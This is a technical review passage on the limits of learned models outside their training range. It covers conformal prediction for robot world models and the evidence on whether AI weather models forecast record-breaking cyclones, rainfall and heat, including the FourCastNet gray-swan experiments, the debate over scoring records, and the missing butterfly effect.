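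### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Conformal prediction sets the size of an uncertainty range from measured errors, so it does not depend on an ensemble's own estimate. Suppose an engineer tests a model on 99 held-out cases and sorts the errors. If the next case is of the same kind, its error has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest, because it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. This works for any model, though a poor model will have a wide range.

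The guarantee requires the 100 errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Starting outside the training range breaks this condition. If all 99 cases are pendulum releases below 90° and the next is at 170°, its error is likely to be among the largest. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) state in *When Environments Shift* that the usual safety guarantees no longer hold after such a shift.

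Steps within one recording are not exchangeable either, so the method needs many separate recordings of a robot. Singh tried a version of it on RWM-U, multiplying the spread by a different factor at each horizon. The required factor was 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps, so a single factor would not have worked at every horizon. When the factors were fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, the one-standard-deviation range contained close to the expected 68% of errors. The two-standard-deviation range should have contained 95% but contained only 84% at 100 steps, because very large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. For models tested on episodes left out of their training, the correction was reliable in only 72 of 180 checks.

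Exchangeability is hard to achieve in control, even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same, because the engineer measures errors under one controller and the planner then uses those error ranges to choose different actions. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) limits this problem by keeping the planner inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. Its guarantee still assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with those measured beforehand. Like the convex hull, an ellipsoid can also contain gaps in the data.

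Rahaman and colleagues instead use a generative model to produce data for the new environment, and widen the ranges to allow for differences between that data and reality. This is safe only if the allowance is large enough, and nobody can measure how large it must be before seeing the new environment.

A robot can also update its ranges as it moves. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses adaptive conformal inference, which widens the range after predictions miss and narrows it after they succeed. There is some evidence that observed errors are a better signal than disagreement. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the difference between the predicted and observed image features doubled while disagreement fell. But the robot can calculate that difference only after it has acted, so it gets no warning about the later steps of a plan, and a walking robot may already be falling when it measures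 its first large error.

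## Do AI weather models forecast events beyond the historical record?

Weather services, like the robot, can't be certain that a forecast has missed a storm until the storm arrives. Leading forecasting centres now run learned dynamics models alongside their physics-based ones. A learned model takes the state of the whole atmosphere on a grid, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and repeats this step to forecast up to about two weeks ahead. Most of these models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. The training data typically start in 1979 and cover about 40 years.

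A physics-based model solves equations of motion that apply to record-breaking weather as well as ordinary weather. A learned model has only 40 years of training examples, so a record-breaking event tests it outside the range of its data in at least one variable. With millions of variables, every day's weather is new in some respect, so researchers usually check whether a single variable, such as rainfall in one city, exceeds its highest value in the training data. They call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example.

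### Deleting the strongest cyclones

Real gray swans are too rare for a large test, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They deleted strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and tested it on later strong cyclones. Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the researchers used pressure to choose which moments to delete from the ERA5 data for 1979–2015.

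| Version | What the researchers deleted |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every moment with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (roughly categories 3–5) |
| Random | The same amount of data, but no moments with strong cyclones |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Moments below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Moments below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |

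The full version is the wide-range control recommended earlier, and the random version shows whether less data matters. Sun and colleagues trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached category 5, the highest, with pressures below 970 hPa. Each copy made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different initial conditions.

The full and random versions forecast the storms' growth fairly well but made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones did much worse. When it started a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, it had some skill for about a day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it started a day after the crossing, from a state outside its training range, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

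In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all 255 forecasts from the version trained on the full data predicted that the storm's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones kept the pressure above 980 hPa for five days, which would have led a forecaster to expect a moderate category 3 storm. Standard scores did not reveal this failure, because that version matched the full one on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

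The strongest storms left in the training data were category 1–2, which left a wide gap between training and test. The forecasts typically went about 8 hPa beyond the training range, while the real storms went at least 18 hPa beyond it, so the model extrapolated slightly, but far too little. Scher and Messori found a similar weakness in a much simpler system in 2019, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Their network could reproduce the Lorenz attractor almost perfectly after training on all of it, but predicted very poorly in any part they had removed from the training data.

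### Learning from storms elsewhere

FourCastNet did much better when its training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean basin. Both versions trained this way predicted strengthening for every storm tested in the basin with the gap, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as the version trained on the full data. The model could have failed this test by learning a separate rule for each ocean, since its inputs implicitly contain information about location.

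Low pressure in the training data was not enough for this kind of transfer. The data without strong tropical cyclones still included many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their low pressure often comes with light winds. Tropical cyclones get their energy from condensing water vapour, and their winds peak near the centre. The global training range therefore covered the pressure of a category 5 cyclone, but not the combination of that pressure with the other variables.

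Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the forces on the air circling a cyclone roughly balance:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation, but forecasts from both the full version and the version without strong cyclones violated it within about 200 km of the centre. Since the full version still predicted strong storms, violating the balance cannot by itself explain the other version's failure.

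A real storm later provided a similar test. In April 2024, it brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km on each side. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined three AI models' forecasts of the storm in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted peaks above 50 mm, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the time and place right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.

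The researchers distinguish two ways an AI model could predict such an event: extrapolation, which means learning from weaker storms near Dubai, and translocation, which means learning from equally strong storms of the same kind elsewhere. The training data contained many such storms between 20° and 50° north. Even at Dubai, the wind and humidity were each within their local range, but their combination, an unusually strong northward flow of moisture, was new.

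Fine-tuning experiments and an analysis of which regions influenced the predictions both suggested translocation, and the researchers found no evidence of extrapolation. This evidence is less direct than the cyclone experiment because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have taken too much computing power. It still shows why a local record may be a weak test of extrapolation for a model trained on global data. The researchers call an event a "global gray swan" only if it is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data.

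### A dispute over records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the largest test on real records, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The study covered places and times in 2018 and 2020 when the weather broke local records in the training data. Messori and colleagues report that 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, although neighbouring grid points often belong to the same event. The AI models mostly did better over all cases, but HRES did better on records at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their size, especially when an event exceeded the old record by a wide margin. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that the AI models had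 limited ability to extrapolate.

Two replies followed in October 2026. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out that all three AI models were deterministic, so each gave one forecast instead of a range. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect prediction of that average will look too low if it is tested only on cases where the outcome was extreme.

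For example, suppose temperatures of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44°C are equally likely, given the information available two days ahead. On average, the best forecast is 40°C. The table shows how that forecast scores if the record is 41°C and a tester keeps only some of the days.

| Days kept | Average outcome | Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40°C | 40°C | 0 |
| Above 41°C (the record) | 43°C | 40°C | −3°C |
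| Above 43°C | 44°C | 40°C | −4°C |

The forecast is the same in every row, but its error grows as the tester selects more extreme days. An underestimate that grows with the margin is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a model has failed to extrapolate. Averaging can also explain why a model predicts too few records, since a forecast of 40°C is never above 41°C, while two in five outcomes are.

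In the other reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) add that HRES is a different type of forecast because it simulates one possible future, so it can predict 42 or 44°C. They argue that comparing it with an average confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

This explains the missing records better than it explains HRES's smaller errors. Suppose a single simulation is equally likely to land on any of the five temperatures, regardless of the real outcome. On record-breaking days it also averages 40°C, but its mean squared error is 18, compared with 10 for the average forecast. The perfect average still has the smaller error, so HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have contained more information about the coming weather, the AI models may have had real weaknesses,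 or the data used for scoring may have favoured HRES.

Wessel and colleagues' results for 2022 also suggest that HRES had better information than a random member of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting states. On record-breaking days, the HRES forecast was above the ensemble average more than 80% of the time. A simulation with no better information than the others would be above that average only about half the time.

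### Which data count as the truth?

Researchers score forecasts against a record of the actual weather, but the available records differ. Besides ERA5, researchers use the starting states of HRES, which ECMWF makes from observations with a newer and more detailed model than ERA5's. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES starting states, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

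Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the deterministic comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both datasets. The table gives the root mean square errors of two-day forecasts for records identified in ERA5.

| Records | Scored against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES starting states | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
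| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES starting states | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat, each type of model outperforms the other when both are scored against the data closest to its own. In one comparison, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states. Scored that way, HRES would do better in this table, by 0.87 to 1.42. They also tested operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES data, and HRES still did better.

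For wind, HRES had the smaller error on records against both datasets, even though all three AI models were more accurate than HRES over all wind cases in ERA5. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases in which both HRES and a given AI model had predicted a record, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5. The AI models' remaining weakness is therefore that they did not predict many of the strong winds that occurred.

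### Do probabilistic models do better?

Newer AI models produce ensembles. GenCast, for example, uses random noise to generate many possible forecasts, so some can predict a record even if their average does not. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) had already reported good results for GenCast on extremes, but the most extreme thresholds it tested were values that occur about once in seven years, well short of a 40-year record.

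Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from operational GenCast, a newer model called WeatherNext 2, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not, so missed records and false alarms both worsen the score. The score includes all days, which avoids the selection problem.

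| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The correction uses the physics-based ensemble's past errors to adjust its average and spread. It removed most of the complete misses, which means that many of them came from bias or a faulty spread that past data could fix. The AI ensembles still had better Brier scores.

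These results treat the HRES starting states as the truth, and both AI models had received extra training on that kind of data. Against ERA5, the ranking was mixed, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, improving the score by 7–10% at three days and by 16–19% at three and a half days. But 50–52% of the station records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

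Van Velthoven and colleagues scored four AI ensembles on how well they forecast the probability and size of heat, cold and wind records. Two days ahead, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% on heat and 34–41% on cold. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold. On wind at two days, three models scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse.

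Part of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement on heat records at two days came from cases in which no record occurred. For heat far beyond the old record (by twice the usual year-to-year variation in monthly extremes), its score was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's. But in the 28 cases where such heat occurred, its error was 18% larger. Selecting only those cases complicates this comparison too, because the physics-based ensemble predicted such extremes 8.3 times as often as they happened, and a forecast that exaggerates will appear accurate on days that turn out extreme. For cold far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 also did better when such cold occurred, with about half the ensemble's error.

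The two replies show that AI ensembles can be the better choice for forecasting local temperature records, but not that the models extrapolate. A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, as in Dubai. The main probabilistic results in both replies also come from a single year, 2022. In their November 2026 review of 73 studies, Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models forecast records better. The review leaves out both replies because it covers only peer-reviewed work. Almost all the record tests it found used deterministic models.

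### Tropical cyclones remain an open case

Wessel and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to tropical cyclones, where forecasting the path and forecasting the strength are different problems. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. However, FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds for much of the forecast, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

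Training on different data can reduce this weakness. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), learns from a database of historical cyclones as well as global weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. The strongest storms were not withheld from training, so the test does not show how the model would handle a cyclone stronger than any in its data.

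In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generative rainfall model for southeast Texas on data that excluded the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. They then gave the model the first hours of a withheld storm and set it to produce an extreme one. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This shows that a generative model can produce storms beyond its training range when set to do so, but not that it can recognise when one is coming, which is harder. Repeating the FourCastNet experiment with a probabilistic weather model would test directly whether such a model can recognise a coming extreme.

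### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

A separate test measures how a weather model responds to very small changes in its initial condition. In a simple chaotic system, every tenfold cut in the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, each further cut adds less time because small, fast motions such as those in storm clouds amplify errors faster than large ones do. Suppose an error takes two days to spread from 500-kilometre features to 1,000-kilometre ones, one day from 250 to 500, half a day from 125 to 250, and so on. It then reaches the 1,000-kilometre scale within 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 days, however small the features in which it begins. Meteorologists call this limit on forecasting the real butterfly effect.

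To test for the butterfly effect, researchers start many forecasts from almost identical states and measure how fast their winds diverge. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that such small differences grew much more slowly in Pangu-Weather, and they later found the same in AI models of several other designs. With larger initial differences, closer to real measurement errors, AI and physics-based models behave similarly.

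In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran four probabilistic models for five days from a single date in June 2021. In all four, differences between ensemble members spread from small scales to large ones, as expected. The researchers conclude that the models do not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales well. The clearest evidence comes from NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with a physics-based core. At scales of about 400 kilometres, its members began with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and did not catch up. The other three models began with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, whose spread was already at its maximum, so they could not show much rapid growth at that scale.

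Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same design and loss, varying whether the data included the fast variables and the time between recorded states. Networks trained on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but had no butterfly effect, and errors in the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals showed rapid, butterfly-like error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

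The time step explains only part of the difference, because even the shortest one did not produce the effect without the fast variables. The explanation also reverses the usual link between accuracy and realism, because a network can learn the average influence of small motions without reproducing the errors they amplify.

The researchers then ran the four published Pangu-Weather networks, which predict 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead. Small differences grew faster in the networks with shorter steps, and the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the one-hour network. This evidence is weaker than the result from the simplified atmosphere. The one-hour network takes 48 steps to reach two days, while the 24-hour network takes only about nine to reach 9.3 days, so accumulated one-step errors could also shorten the one-hour network's range. At the smallest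 scales, its forecasts also came to differ from one another by more than the variation in ERA5 allows. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the rapid growth of differences in the one-hour network is the real butterfly effect.

Running weather backwards gave further evidence that AI models learn a smoother system than the real atmosphere. Friction and mixing erase detail, so a physics-based simulation run backwards amplifies tiny errors until it fails. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to predict earlier states from later ones, and it remained skilful 6.5 days into the past. Its forward counterpart remained skilful 9.1 days into the future.

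### Starting from a different climate

Climate change shifts initial conditions everywhere at once. Sun and colleagues' cyclone paper cites a 2024 study by Rackow and colleagues, which found that the short-range skill of AI weather models is relatively robust under climate change. That is encouraging for daily forecasts, but a slow drift back to the training climate can be too small to notice in a short forecast. Suppose a model starts from an atmosphere 3°C warmer than its training climate and loses 2% of the remaining difference at every six-hour step. It would be 0.2°C too cold after one day and 2.7°C too cold after 30 days.

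One proposed remedy is to add simulations of warmer climates to the training data, but Messori and colleagues describe this as largely untested. Researchers could also use such simulations to train a wide-range control model on both current and warmer climates.

AI models can get the frequency of rare events wrong even in an unchanged climate. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and used it to simulate 50,000 summers. Heat waves occurred at the wrong rate in these simulations, even those that PlaSim produces about once a decade. The AI model's forecasts were still good enough to rank PlaSim simulations by how likely they were to lead to extreme heat. The researchers repeatedly copied the highest-ranked simulations and dropped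 others, which let them estimate the frequency of heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years from ensembles of just 400 PlaSim runs.
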